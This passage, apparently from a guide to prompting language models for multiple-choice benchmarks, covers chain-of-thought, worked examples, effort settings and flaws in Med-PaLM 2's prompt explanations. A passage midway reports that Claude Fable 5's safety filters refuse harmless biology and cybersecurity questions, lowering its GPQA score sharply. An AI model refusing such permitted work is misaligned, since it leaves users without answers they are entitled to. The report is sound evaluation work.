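The ordinary models generally became more accurate on average, but three of the five became less dependable. To see how both can happen, let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly on one attempt. The probability of at least $k$ correct answers in 25 independent attempts is

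$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{25} \binom{25}{j} p^{j}(1-p)^{25-j}$$

Meincke and colleagues counted a question as passed at three thresholds: 51% of attempts correct (13 of 25), 90% (23 of 25) and 100%. A question that a model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.9$ on each attempt is almost certain to pass at 51%, but has a 54% chance of passing at 90% and a 7% chance at 100%.

Suppose a hypothetical model that answers directly always gets 100 of the 198 questions right and the other 98 wrong. Its average score and its perfect-score rate, the share of questions it answers correctly on all 25 attempts, are both 50.5%. When it reasons step by step, it gets the first group right 96% of the time and the second group 30% of the time. Its average rises to 63%, but its expected perfect-score rate falls to 18%, or 36 questions. Step-by-step reasoning helps it answer some hard questions but causes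 occasional errors on easy ones, which is how Meincke and colleagues interpret their own results.

The right threshold depends on the purpose of the test. Requiring a perfect score is far too strict for a safety evaluation of whether a model can ever supply a dangerous answer, since a user can try again. A hospital that plans to act on a single answer would care more about occasional errors.

Ordinary models also took 35% to 600% longer with a chain-of-thought prompt than with the direct prompt, or about 5 to 15 seconds more per question. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds. Their scores rose or fell by around three points, which is about six of the 198 questions. These models had few significant changes at the correctness thresholds: o4-mini gained 5.6 points at the 51% threshold, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.1 points at 90% and 13.1 at 100%.

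Part of the gain for ordinary models came from a weak baseline, because the direct prompt stopped many of them from writing the short chain of thought they produced when given no instruction. For those models, *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that asking for steps made little difference compared with giving no instruction. The study covers a single benchmark and models that developers have since replaced, so its exact figures will not carry over, but newer models reason by default more often, so asking for steps adds even less.

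Asking a reasoning model to reason more may help more than just asking it to reason. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview medical questions with two different prompts. One described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer. The other told the model to take as much time as it needed and said the user would be very sad about a hasty mistake. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with them. Evaluators can now control the amount of reasoning more directly with effort levels.

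### When worked examples lower the score

A Microsoft team raised GPT-4's medical scores with Medprompt, which combines retrieved examples, chain of thought and voting. This gave Nori and colleagues reason to try worked examples on o1-preview a year later. Five examples significantly lowered the model's accuracy on MedQA across three runs. On the other medical tests the effect varied but was negative on average. Voting over several runs helped on every test, and a more detailed task description helped slightly.

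The examples may have suited this model poorly. The template included the phrase "multiple choice questions (with answers)" and ended with an open bracket for the answer letter, much like the direct prompts of 2022. Still, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with full Medprompt.

DeepSeek reported the same problem two months later. *DeepSeek-R1* lists sensitivity to prompts among the model's limitations and states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends describing the problem, specifying the output format and giving no examples. The statement includes no figure for the size of the loss.

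One possible explanation was that the usual examples, short solutions that people had written for weaker models, held reasoning models back. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using long, high-quality reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as the examples. For each test question, a search program picked the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. The experiments covered five open reasoning models, two of which had been trained on R1's reasoning, so the examples should have resembled their training data.

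Adding examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for every model on both benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three examples by 4 to 8. On AIME 2025, one example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 points and three by up to 35, though these figures are rough because AIME has only 30 questions.

Some of the errors occurred because the example resembled the test question. In one case, the example asked for two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each added to about 18. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, which depends on the last digit and an alternating sum. The model copied the two groups of 18 and got the question wrong. In other cases, the example contained a useful method, such as listing every forbidden arrangement of chairs,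 but the model failed to apply it.

An example can interfere with the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers let the model reason with the example in view, then removed the example before the model answered. This recovered part of the loss, so the example had been distorting the final answer. Scores were still lower than with no example, which suggests that the example had also harmed the reasoning.

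To fix this, they had the model compare the example with the new question, write down the general method, and then solve the question without seeing the example. With an added round of self-correction, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score 4.8 points above its score with no examples. Reasoning models can therefore benefit from worked solutions, but pasting them above the question works poorly.

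Ordinary models show a milder version of the change. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B reasoned best without examples, while older or weaker models such as Llama 2 7B improved significantly with them. For the stronger models, the examples mainly showed the required output format, which an evaluator can usually get with a one-sentence instruction.

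### What developers advise

Anthropic disagrees with DeepSeek about including examples in prompts. *Prompting best practices* states that a few well-chosen examples improve accuracy and consistency, and that they work alongside thinking. This advice covers much newer models, but it is meant for every kind of task, including many that depend on tone and layout, and it includes no scores. The losses on GPQA and MedQA come from controlled tests on older or smaller models. Those losses are the better guide for multiple-choice exams until someone repeats the tests on current models.

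Developers mostly advise against giving these models step-by-step instructions. Nori and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI told o1 users that chain-of-thought prompting was unnecessary and advised against it. *I Swapped the Model and Got Worse Results*, a developer's blog post (desty, 2026), reports that the official guides for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both warn against old prompts that spell out every step. Anthropic prefers a general request to think thoroughly over a hand-written plan when thinking is on. It keeps manual chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when thinking is off.

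Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* advises users to raise the effort level before trying to fix shallow reasoning with a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* states that on most tasks, thinking at low effort beats no thinking at a similar cost. If that holds for exam questions, lowering the effort is a better way to save money than turning thinking off, and the main reason to turn it off in an evaluation is to measure what the reasoning contributes.

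On the newest Claude models, a chain-of-thought prompt can backfire. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to reproduce or explain the model's internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal. If the evaluator has set up a fallback, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A bare "think step by step" may well be harmless, but a benchmark template that requires the full reasoning before the answer letter could produce refusals or answers from a different model. Evaluators can request Claude's thinking text, but Anthropic supplies only a summary.

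### How testers set up a run in 2026

Developers now tend to report scores from a model's highest effort setting. For the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's standard set-up was adaptive thinking at maximum effort, with default sampling and scores averaged over five trials, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own publications and did not rerun the tests, so comparisons between the scores can mix different prompts, effort levels and numbers of trials.

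Maximum effort is a sensible default for finding out what a model can do, but it does not always give the best score. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) that Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max. More effort can also raise a score substantially. Digital Applied reports that a Claude model's score on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test, rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% at every setting. Neither is a multiple-choice test, but an evaluator can see how effort affects one by running a sample of its questions at two or three levels.

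Independent testers also report their settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) prints the effort level beside each model's score, for example max for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol and high for Grok 4.6. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists maximum effort, a temperature of 1.0 and an output limit of 128,000 tokens. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same effort level and output limit but the default temperature. No step-by-step instruction appears in these records, because the effort setting has replaced it.

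Refusals have become a much bigger source of error than prompt wording. Fable 5's safety filters for biology and cybersecurity sometimes block harmless questions. Vals AI passed each refused question to Opus 4.8, which affected scores most on a few tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% with refusals marked wrong.

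The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score came from the older model. The lower score fairly describes what a user of Fable 5 alone would get, but it understates the model's knowledge of science. Safety evaluators need the refusal rate reported separately, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone could later remove or evade the filter.

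### Where the prompt can still make a difference

The strongest models have little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. The website jc-aiwiki cites a score of 94.1% from the June system card and calls the test saturated. At that score, a model misses about 12 questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys. MedQA was close to its limit by 2024, when Nori and colleagues noted that mislabelled and ambiguous questions might already be lowering o1-preview's score.

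Models are also close to the human score on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for nine people without specialist training, and the SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. The leaderboard averages five runs, and the team also tries a prompt designed for the test. Models have more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that are only partly multiple-choice, where Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions.

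A better prompt may not raise a low score. Three of the six models that Jullien and colleagues tested on clinical inference were reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The six scored poorly but tended to give the same answer each time, with an average consistency of 0.87, so more samples are unlikely to correct their errors. Small open models, by contrast, still have room to improve on nearly every benchmark described so far, and the choice between direct and step-by-step prompts still matters for them.

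For a model without a thinking mode, an evaluator should ask for step-by-step reasoning on any test that involves calculation or several linked facts, and run a sample of the questions with a prompt that asks only for the answer, for comparison. Worked examples are worth trying if the model is old or small, but it makes sense to start without them on a newer one.

If the model has a thinking switch, the cleanest comparison uses the same prompt and changes only the switch. To find the highest score, the evaluator should turn thinking on and try both high and maximum effort.

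For a model that always reasons before answering, the prompt needs only the question, the options and the answer format. The evaluator should leave out examples and requests to display the reasoning, set a generous token limit, run the test several times, and report refusals separately. A low reasoning-effort setting is the closest available substitute for direct answering, but only answers produced without thinking tokens count as direct, and those will mostly be answers to easy questions.

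## Wording the instruction

A model that does not reason by default needs an instruction to do so. Most rewordings of that instruction change the score very little. The ones that lower it substantially either contradict themselves or ask for a kind of reasoning that does not suit the questions.

### The Med-PaLM 2 instruction

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports Google's tests of Med-PaLM 2, a model built on PaLM 2 and trained further on medical questions. The tests used the same four-part instruction for MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects in MMLU, and later medical work has copied it.

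| Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "The following are multiple choice questions about medical knowledge." | Names the format and the subject |
| "Solve them in a step-by-step fashion," | Asks for reasoning |
| "starting by summarizing the available information." | Sets what the reasoning begins with |
| "Output a single option from the four options as the final answer." | Fixes the form of the answer and puts it last |

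The opening line matters most for a model trained only to continue text, which has to infer from the prompt whether the text is an exam or a textbook. A model trained to follow instructions can infer this from the lettered options. The last line rules out answers such as "A or C" and diagnoses that are not on the list. The worked examples after the instruction also show the form the answer should take.

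In the first Med-PaLM instruction, published five months earlier, Singhal and colleagues named the task and asked for steps and a single option, but did not mention a summary. For MedMCQA, they told the model it could solve the questions step by step "or by referring to Wikipedia articles on medicine for help", although the set-up gave it no way to look anything up.

Both papers use a separate, identically worded instruction for PubMedQA, which is to work from the abstract step by step and consider "the strength of scientific evidence" before choosing an answer. The phrase about evidence is included because "maybe" is one of the options. A model can find the right sentence in the abstract and still answer incorrectly if it cannot tell a firm result from an inconclusive one.

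The direct-answer prompt for PubMedQA in the Med-PaLM 2 paper defines when to give each answer: "yes" or "no" only if the context supports a definitive answer, and "maybe" otherwise, for instance when the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others. The chain-of-thought version omits this definition, so the model has to infer it from the examples. An evaluator who tests a model without examples would do well to include it.

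### Does asking for a summary help?

The summary clause may help when the question is long. A MedQA case description often includes normal findings and vital signs that have no bearing on the answer. If the model first writes down the relevant facts, they appear close to the answer without the irrelevant details, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them. In the leukaemia question, a summary that mentioned the t(9;22) translocation would give the model a second chance to use it.

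MedMCQA questions are much shorter. For example, one in the Med-PaLM prompts asks only which of four drugs raises prolactin most. This leaves nothing to summarise, so the instruction to summarise can only make the model repeat the question. A summary can also do harm, because an error in it can cause mistakes in every later step. Omissions matter less, since the original question stays in the prompt.

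No published experiment appears to have compared this instruction with and without the clause. The MedQA score rose from about 67% to 86.5% between the two Med-PaLM papers, but the clause's effect can't be isolated because Google also changed the underlying model, the medical training, the opening line of the worked explanations and the way of combining several answers.

Judging from a single question, Med-PaLM 2 seems to have imitated the examples in its prompt instead of following the clause. None of the worked MedQA explanations in the prompt opens with a summary of the case. The paper prints eleven chains of thought that the model wrote for one question, about a man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. All eleven begin with "Cisplatin is", naming the drug, and none summarises the case.

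Liévin and colleagues came closest to testing the wording in an appendix, where they tried 30 prompts on 100 American licensing questions with InstructGPT. The model scored 42% with "Let's summarize the facts step by step", 40% with "Let's think step by step" and 39% when it answered directly. The researchers put the uncertainty on each score at about five points, so a difference of two questions is too small to show which wording is better.

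Zhou, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Thread of Thought Unraveling Chaotic Contexts*, make a stronger claim for summaries, though on a different task. They gave models questions about obscure facts and retrieved passages of mixed relevance, then scored their free-text answers. Their preferred phrase asks the model to walk through the passages in manageable parts, "summarizing and analyzing as we go". On one of their two question sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.4% with this phrase and 48.2% with "Let's think step by step". Llama 2 70B scored 56.1% and 52.5%, respectively.

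They picked this phrase as the best of 30 and credit its success partly to its request for summaries. Their table gives little support for that explanation. The seven phrases that ask for summaries average 48%, or 47% without the winner, and the other 23 average 47%. Something else about the winning phrase may have helped, or its score may have been due to chance.

The clause has spread anyway. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), which describes a family of open medical models, includes the Med-PaLM 2 wording and several paraphrases among its instruction templates. Some of the paraphrases keep the request for a summary, and at least one drops it.

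### How much the phrase matters

*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, 2024) reports a broader comparison from early 2023, covering ten zero-shot strategies on six models, with 33 questions from each of six multiple-choice datasets. Because the datasets have different numbers of options, the scores are given as Krippendorff's alpha. Here, alpha measures agreement with the right answers and is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score. The table shows five of the ten strategies.

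| Strategy | GPT-4, all datasets | Six models, all datasets | Six models, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out step by step, to be sure of the right answer | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Rephrase the question, then reason | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Answer, criticise the answer, then answer again | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Question and options only | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

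GPT-4 did better with each of the nine reasoning prompts than with the bare question. The confidence intervals of those nine overlap, so their ranking is unreliable. The top-scoring prompt came from an automated prompt search, and its lead over "Let's think step by step" is well within the margin of error.

Rephrasing the question, which is similar to summarising it, had the highest average over the six models. Hebenstreit's team suggests that it helps to clarify the ambiguous questions in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Rephrasing scored 0.42 there, against 0.24 for the bare question, but "Let's think step by step" scored 0.46 without any rephrasing. On MedQA, rephrasing did no better than the bare question, although the long case descriptions there should benefit most from being restated.

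A phrase's score on a small sample can easily mislead. Liévin and colleagues took the three best phrases from their 100-question trial, added "Let's think step by step" and its variant "like a medical expert", and ran all five on the full test set.

| Phrase | 100 trial questions | Full MedQA test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 40 | 47.1 |
| The same, "like a medical expert" | 43 | 46.8 |
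| Inductive reasoning | 48 | 46.0 |
| Differentiate like a medical expert | 47 | 45.6 |
| Derive the differential diagnosis | 48 | 45.1 |

The plainest of the five phrases had the lowest trial score but the highest final score, ahead of the trial's three winners. The final scores are within two points of one another, so the five phrases probably work about equally well on these questions, and the differences in their trial scores were probably mostly due to chance.

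Later work also suggests that wording has little effect. Sprague and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets with four reasoning phrases from the literature, each placed at the start of the model's reply. Average results differed very little between phrases, and none was consistently best. *RegioZH* (2026), a study of how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, reworded its chain-of-thought and role-playing instructions twice each and tested five models. The standard deviation across wordings averaged 0.87 points and never exceeded 1.5.

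One explanation is that a model treats many different phrases as the same request. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that accompanies step-by-step reasoning. On GSM8K, prompts such as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" triggered the same pattern as an explicit request for steps, sometimes more strongly, and led to similar accuracy. In the published version of the first Med-PaLM paper, Singhal and colleagues tried non-medical chain-of-thought prompts on medical questions and concluded that the prompts prime a model for a type of problem rather than give it new knowledge.

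Wording matters more when the instruction calls for reasoning that doesn't suit the questions. On PubMedQA, InstructGPT scored between 55.6% and 66.2% with the same five phrases, a much wider range than on MedQA. The lowest score came from the instruction to derive a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. PubMedQA questions are about whether a study supports a conclusion, and usually there is no patient to diagnose. Direct answering scored 73.2%, higher than any of the five phrases.

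The instruction's position can matter with older models. Hebenstreit's team tested one phrase both before and after the question. Davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.33 with the phrase before the question and 0.53 with it after. The differences were much smaller for the other five models. Putting the instruction after the question takes no extra effort and is safer when the question is long.

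### Why the letter has to come last

A model that writes the answer letter first is answering directly, because the explanation that follows cannot affect its choice. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that reasoning after the answer brought no benefit.

Asking for an answer, a critique and then a second answer lets the model revise its first answer, but it was one of the weaker strategies in Hebenstreit's comparison and scored about the same on average as the question alone. The researchers could not score some of the outputs because they contained several answers.

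An answer already in the text strongly influences the model. In an experiment described in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model answered correctly in 17% of trials when given a chain of reasoning that stopped before stating an answer, compared with 8% when given only the question. When the researchers added a closing line that stated a wrong answer, the model repeated it in 62% of trials and never gave the right one. The line came after the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't directly test a prompt that asks for the letter first. Still, if one sentence can override a whole chain of reasoning, a letter the model has already given will probably influence the explanation it writes next.

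Some published prompts ask for reasoning and then tell the model to give only the answer. The chain-of-thought prompt in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, tells the model to explain its reasoning step by step and select the correct answer, but then adds, "You only need to output the option." A model that follows this last instruction answers without writing out any reasoning, yet its score is still reported as a chain-of-thought result.

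*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar problem. Its chain-of-thought prompts for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, still told the model to output only the answer, and the paper warns readers not to treat those runs as free reasoning. For ARC-Challenge, the researchers also tested a prompt that allowed up to four short steps before a final answer line, which removes the conflict. An evaluator can catch the mistake by reading a few outputs or checking their length, since outputs that average three tokens contain no reasoning.

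*MedCoast* (2026) goes to the other extreme. Its prompt for medical multiple-choice questions forbids the model to choose an option until earlier steps have justified it. The model must write 3 to 20 steps, each with one justification of roughly 20 to 30 words. It must not assume facts about the patient that the question leaves out. If something important is missing, it should name the gap and then make the most reasonable inference. The researchers use the prompt to collect reasoning for analysis, which probably explains the strict step format. On an ordinary test, the three-step minimum would only pad answers to one-line recall questions.

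The *MedCoast* prompt also instructs the model to use the findings to eliminate options. Doctors are taught to do this, but the evidence that it helps a model is weak. In a 100-question trial by Liévin and colleagues, InstructGPT scored 40% with "Let's think step by step", 36% when told to work by elimination, and 31% when told to go through the options from least to most likely. The sample is small and the model is old. In an example of what can go wrong from Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma correctly answered candidiasis when asked directly, but when it reasoned through the options, it chose tuberculosis despite noting that tuberculosis is rare in children.

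### An instruction for one question

Here is an instruction for a question like the leukaemia one, for a model that does not reason by default and sees no worked examples:

> The following is a multiple-choice question about medicine.
>
> [Question and options A to D]
>
> First list the relevant facts about the patient. Then reason step by step. Do not choose an option until you have finished reasoning.
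>
> If more than one option seems defensible, choose the best one.
>
> On the last line, write "Answer:" followed by one letter.

The first line only names the task. It does not tell the model to act as a medical expert, because that instruction made no useful difference on the full MedQA test. The question comes next, before the requests, so that the requests are as close as possible to where the model starts writing.

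The line about facts narrows the Med-PaLM 2 summary clause to the facts that matter to the question, since a complete summary of a long case would repeat irrelevant details. This is the least certain part of the instruction, and the evaluator should delete it for short recall questions. For PubMedQA, the evaluator should replace it with a request to judge how firmly the abstract supports a conclusion, and define "maybe".

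The instruction uses the plain phrase "Reason step by step" because no elaborate phrase has reliably worked better. The sentence after it keeps the model from choosing an answer too early. The instruction does not prescribe a method such as elimination, so the model can calculate on one question and recall a fact on the next.

The line about defensible options is for flawed questions that have more than one reasonable answer. Hebenstreit's team found some of these in the benchmarks, and the more advanced models tended to point out the problem and decline to choose. Such a response may be better than a guess, but a program that expects one letter will mark it wrong. The last line puts the letter in a fixed place after the reasoning, where the program can find it.

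For a reasoning model, the evaluator can delete the paragraph about facts and steps and keep the rest of the prompt. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) tested models on corrected versions of 15 older benchmarks. They asked ordinary models to think step by step but left the request out for o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Thinking. Because the models in such a comparison receive different prompts, the evaluator should publish both versions with the scores.

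## Writing the worked explanations

An evaluator using worked examples has to choose the questions, write the explanations or have a model write them, order the examples and check the result. On most multiple-choice tests, the examples add only a point or two to an ordinary model's score. Mistakes are easy to make, and a widely copied medical prompt contains several.

### The runner with rib pain

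The Med-PaLM 2 prompt for MedQA has five worked examples, which Singhal and colleagues give in full. The first is about a 22-year-old marathon runner whose right ribs hurt when he runs long distances. His heart and lungs are normal, but he has an "exhalation dysfunction" at ribs 4 and 5 on the right. The examinee must choose the muscle that would be most useful for correcting it by a direct method.

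> A) Anterior scalene
> B) Latissimus dorsi
> C) Pectoralis minor
> D) Quadratus lumborum

The explanation has two sentences. The first is "Let's solve this step-by-step, referring to authoritative sources as needed." The second identifies the pectoralis minor as the only option that arises from the outer surfaces of ribs 3 to 5. The next line is "Answer: (C)".

The letter is right, but most of the reasoning is missing. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, describes an exhalation dysfunction as ribs stuck in the lowered position, unable to rise when the patient breathes in. A direct technique moves them towards the position they resist, so the therapist needs a muscle that pulls ribs 4 and 5 up. The pectoralis minor runs from those ribs to the shoulder blade and, according to Learn Muscles' *Pectoralis Minor*, raises the ribs when the shoulder blade stays still. Osmosis' *Muscle energy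 for rib somatic dysfunction* (2021), a page for medical students, lists it as the muscle for ribs 3 to 5 and the anterior scalene as one of the muscles for rib 1. The other two options act on the lowest ribs.

The explanation in the prompt covers only where the muscle attaches, which happens to be enough because none of the other options attaches to ribs 4 and 5. If the serratus anterior had been an option, the explanation would have fitted two answers.

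The question about the runner also appears in the Med-PaLM 2 prompt for MMLU, with a different explanation. This one rules out the other three muscles because they attach elsewhere, and it omits the line about authoritative sources. It also suggests that the pectoralis minor could be causing the pain, although the question is not about the cause.

### Five examples, four Ds

| Patient | Answer | Main gap in the explanation |
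|---|---|---|
| Runner with rib pain | C | What the dysfunction is, and why this muscle would correct it |
| Man with low back pain | D | None to speak of: it lists three findings and rules out the other options |
| Man with a sore throat and runny nose | D | Allergic rhinitis, which is one of the options |
| Widow with new checking and counting rituals | D | The rituals |
| Man with an adrenal mass and high blood pressure | D | The raised metanephrines in his urine, the best evidence for the tumour |

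The explanation for the question about the widow is the weakest. She has felt sad and lost her appetite since her husband died, but she also rechecks her door lock five times before leaving home and counts out exactly five pieces of toilet paper. Those rituals point to obsessive-compulsive disorder, which doctors treat with drugs that act on serotonin. The explanation omits the rituals and is based instead on her sadness and the claims that only dopamine and serotonin can increase positive emotions and that serotonin also affects digestion. The chosen answer is correct, but a model that copied this method would mistake obsessive-compulsive disorder for ordinary sadness.

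The letters run C, D, D, D, D. If the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the four letters, the probability that at least four of five examples share a letter is

$$4\left[\binom{5}{4}\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4\frac{3}{4}+\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^5\right]=\frac{1}{16}$$

An evaluator who never checks the letters will get a set this lopsided about once in 16 prompts. The three PubMedQA examples are worse because the answer to all of them is "no". A prompt with only those examples doesn't demonstrate when to answer "yes" or "maybe".

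The four Ds may draw a model towards D when it is unsure. Models shift towards A when researchers make A the correct answer to every example, but that pattern is more extreme. Nobody seems to have rerun the Med-PaLM 2 prompt with balanced letters, so the size of the effect here is unknown. If there is a bias, it did not ruin GPT-4's accuracy, which was 83.8% on MedQA with these five examples and 81.4% with five examples without explanations. An evaluator can check for the bias by comparing how often the model answers D with how often D is correct.

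None of the five explanations opens with the summary required by the instruction, although the back-pain one comes close by restating the three examination findings. It is unknown whether the missing summaries lowered accuracy.

The line about authoritative sources replaced an odder one from the first Med-PaLM prompt for MedQA, where each explanation began "We refer to Wikipedia articles on medicine for help." Neither model could open Wikipedia or anything else during the test. A model might imitate the line by inventing a reference. Med-PaLM 2 shows no sign of this, since none of the eleven published chains of thought on the bladder cancer question cites a source. But a model more prone to making up citations might, and the line has no demonstrated benefit, so deleting it is safer.

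### What the explanation contributes

An explanation might help by supplying facts, by demonstrating a way of reasoning, or just by showing the model what a finished answer looks like. In early experiments, researchers tried to separate these effects by damaging the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the right answers in examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. They tested only classification tasks, as *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* points out, and their examples had no explanations.

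Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, added explanations to examples for reading-comprehension and inference questions. Three of the four models improved slightly or moderately, and only the newest improved substantially. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues wrote worked examples with invalid reasoning steps. Models prompted with these examples still reached 80 to 90% of the performance they had with valid steps. Relevance to the question and a sensible order mattered much more than validity.

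By that account, the widow's explanation may lower a score only slightly, because it is about the patient and leads to an option, even though it is wrong about why serotonin is the answer.

Singhal and colleagues ran a medical test of the same idea for the version of the first Med-PaLM paper published in *Nature*. They replaced the medical examples with arithmetic problems about people's ages, discounted sweets and the price of coffee, each turned into a multiple-choice question with a worked solution. The instruction still described the test as medical. Singhal and colleagues then compared Flan-PaLM's scores with both sets of examples, using a majority vote over several chains:

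| Benchmark | Arithmetic examples | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 77.2 | 75.2 |

With the worked explanation of Kody's age in its prompt, the model did almost as well on the licensing exam questions in MedQA as it did with five medical cases. The gap is about 28 questions out of 1,273, which is small but probably more than sampling randomness, because four repeat runs varied by only about 0.3 points. The medical examples can't have supplied much knowledge that the model needed.

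The comparison also changed other things. The arithmetic prompt for MedQA has four examples instead of five, and their answers are B, D, A and D, in that order. For PubMedQA, the arithmetic examples answer "yes", "maybe" and "no" once each, while the medical ones all answer "no". The better balance could explain why the arithmetic prompt did better on PubMedQA, despite a typing error in one of its examples, which labels both "no" and "maybe" as option C and then gives C as the answer.

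A similar problem affects Flan-PaLM's tie between direct answering and chain of thought on MedQA. The five example questions in the direct prompt, with the answers D, A, A, C and A, are different from those in the chain-of-thought prompt, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of the explanations. To isolate it, an evaluator should keep the same questions in the same order and delete only the explanations.

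The content of the examples seems to matter even less for more recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH with damaged examples. One version replaced half the words with "XXX", another shuffled all the words, and a third replaced every word. In most settings accuracy did not fall significantly, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing. The researchers think these models ignore the worked solutions in the prompt because their training data already contained so many.

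Another of their experiments shows that the examples were still affecting the format of the answers. The standard marking program for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, but the instruction told models to put the answer in a box, and models without examples often wrote more after the box. Examples that ended with "So the answer is" led models to finish in a form the program could read. The researchers blanked out the questions, then the solutions as well, and finally that phrase. Scores fell each time, but they dropped to the level of a prompt with no examples only when the phrase was removed. Once the program took the answer from the box instead, the prompt with no examples did best.

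All of this work from 2025 is on mathematics with numerical answers, which these models have been trained on heavily. The content of the examples may matter more for medical questions. But the arithmetic test on Flan-PaLM supports the same conclusion as the 2025 work, and if the only goal is a high score, the format of the explanations and their last line probably matter more than the quality of their medical content.

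### Explanations written by clinicians and by models

Good explanations take time to write, and few evaluators have a specialist for every subject. They can instead use existing explanations, such as the expert commentaries that come with some medical question sets, or have a model write new ones.

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) was an early attempt to have a model write the explanations. A program picked a varied set of questions, and GPT-3 wrote the reasoning for each. Across ten datasets, the resulting prompts matched or beat hand-written ones. Varying the questions also limits the damage from errors, because if the model gets one kind of question wrong, only one or two of the examples are likely to contain the mistake. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes hand-written prompts as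 taking effort and generalising poorly, and automatic ones as often unstable.

Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) made the most direct comparison on medical questions in the Medprompt paper, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They tested GPT-4 with two prompts, each containing five fixed examples, and used no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA with the clinicians' explanations from Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% with explanations it had written itself, a difference of about 39 correct answers.

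Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations suited the model better, or that the experts' explanations contained assumptions that did not hold for every question. They also note that GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which makes it hard to tell whether the result depended on who wrote the explanations or on how detailed they were. The clinicians' explanation for the runner is one sentence of anatomy after a stock opening. The clinicians' explanations might have worked as well if they had spelled out every step, and GPT-4's might have worked less well if cut to one sentence. If the two prompts also used different questions, the four Ds are another possible cause.

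The team had GPT-4 answer questions from the training set, writing out its reasoning before each answer. They kept an explanation only if its answer matched the known one. The paper is not entirely clear about whether GPT-4 could see the correct answer while it wrote. In one place it describes giving GPT-4 pairs of questions and correct answers, but the template contains only the question and the options. If GPT-4 could see the correct answer, it could write reasoning to fit it, and the filter would remove almost nothing.

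*From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) openly used explanations written to reach a known answer. GPT-4 received solved MMLU questions and wrote a short analysis of the key term in each one "in order to lead to the answer". This is quick and produces the right format, but the correct letter at the end is not evidence that the analysis is sound.

### Right letter, wrong reason

Even when the model cannot see the answer, a filter that checks only the letter lets some bad reasoning through, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's explanation is sound with probability $s$, and that sound explanations always reach the right answer. Unsound ones reach it anyway with probability $u$. The share of unsound explanations among those the filter keeps is then

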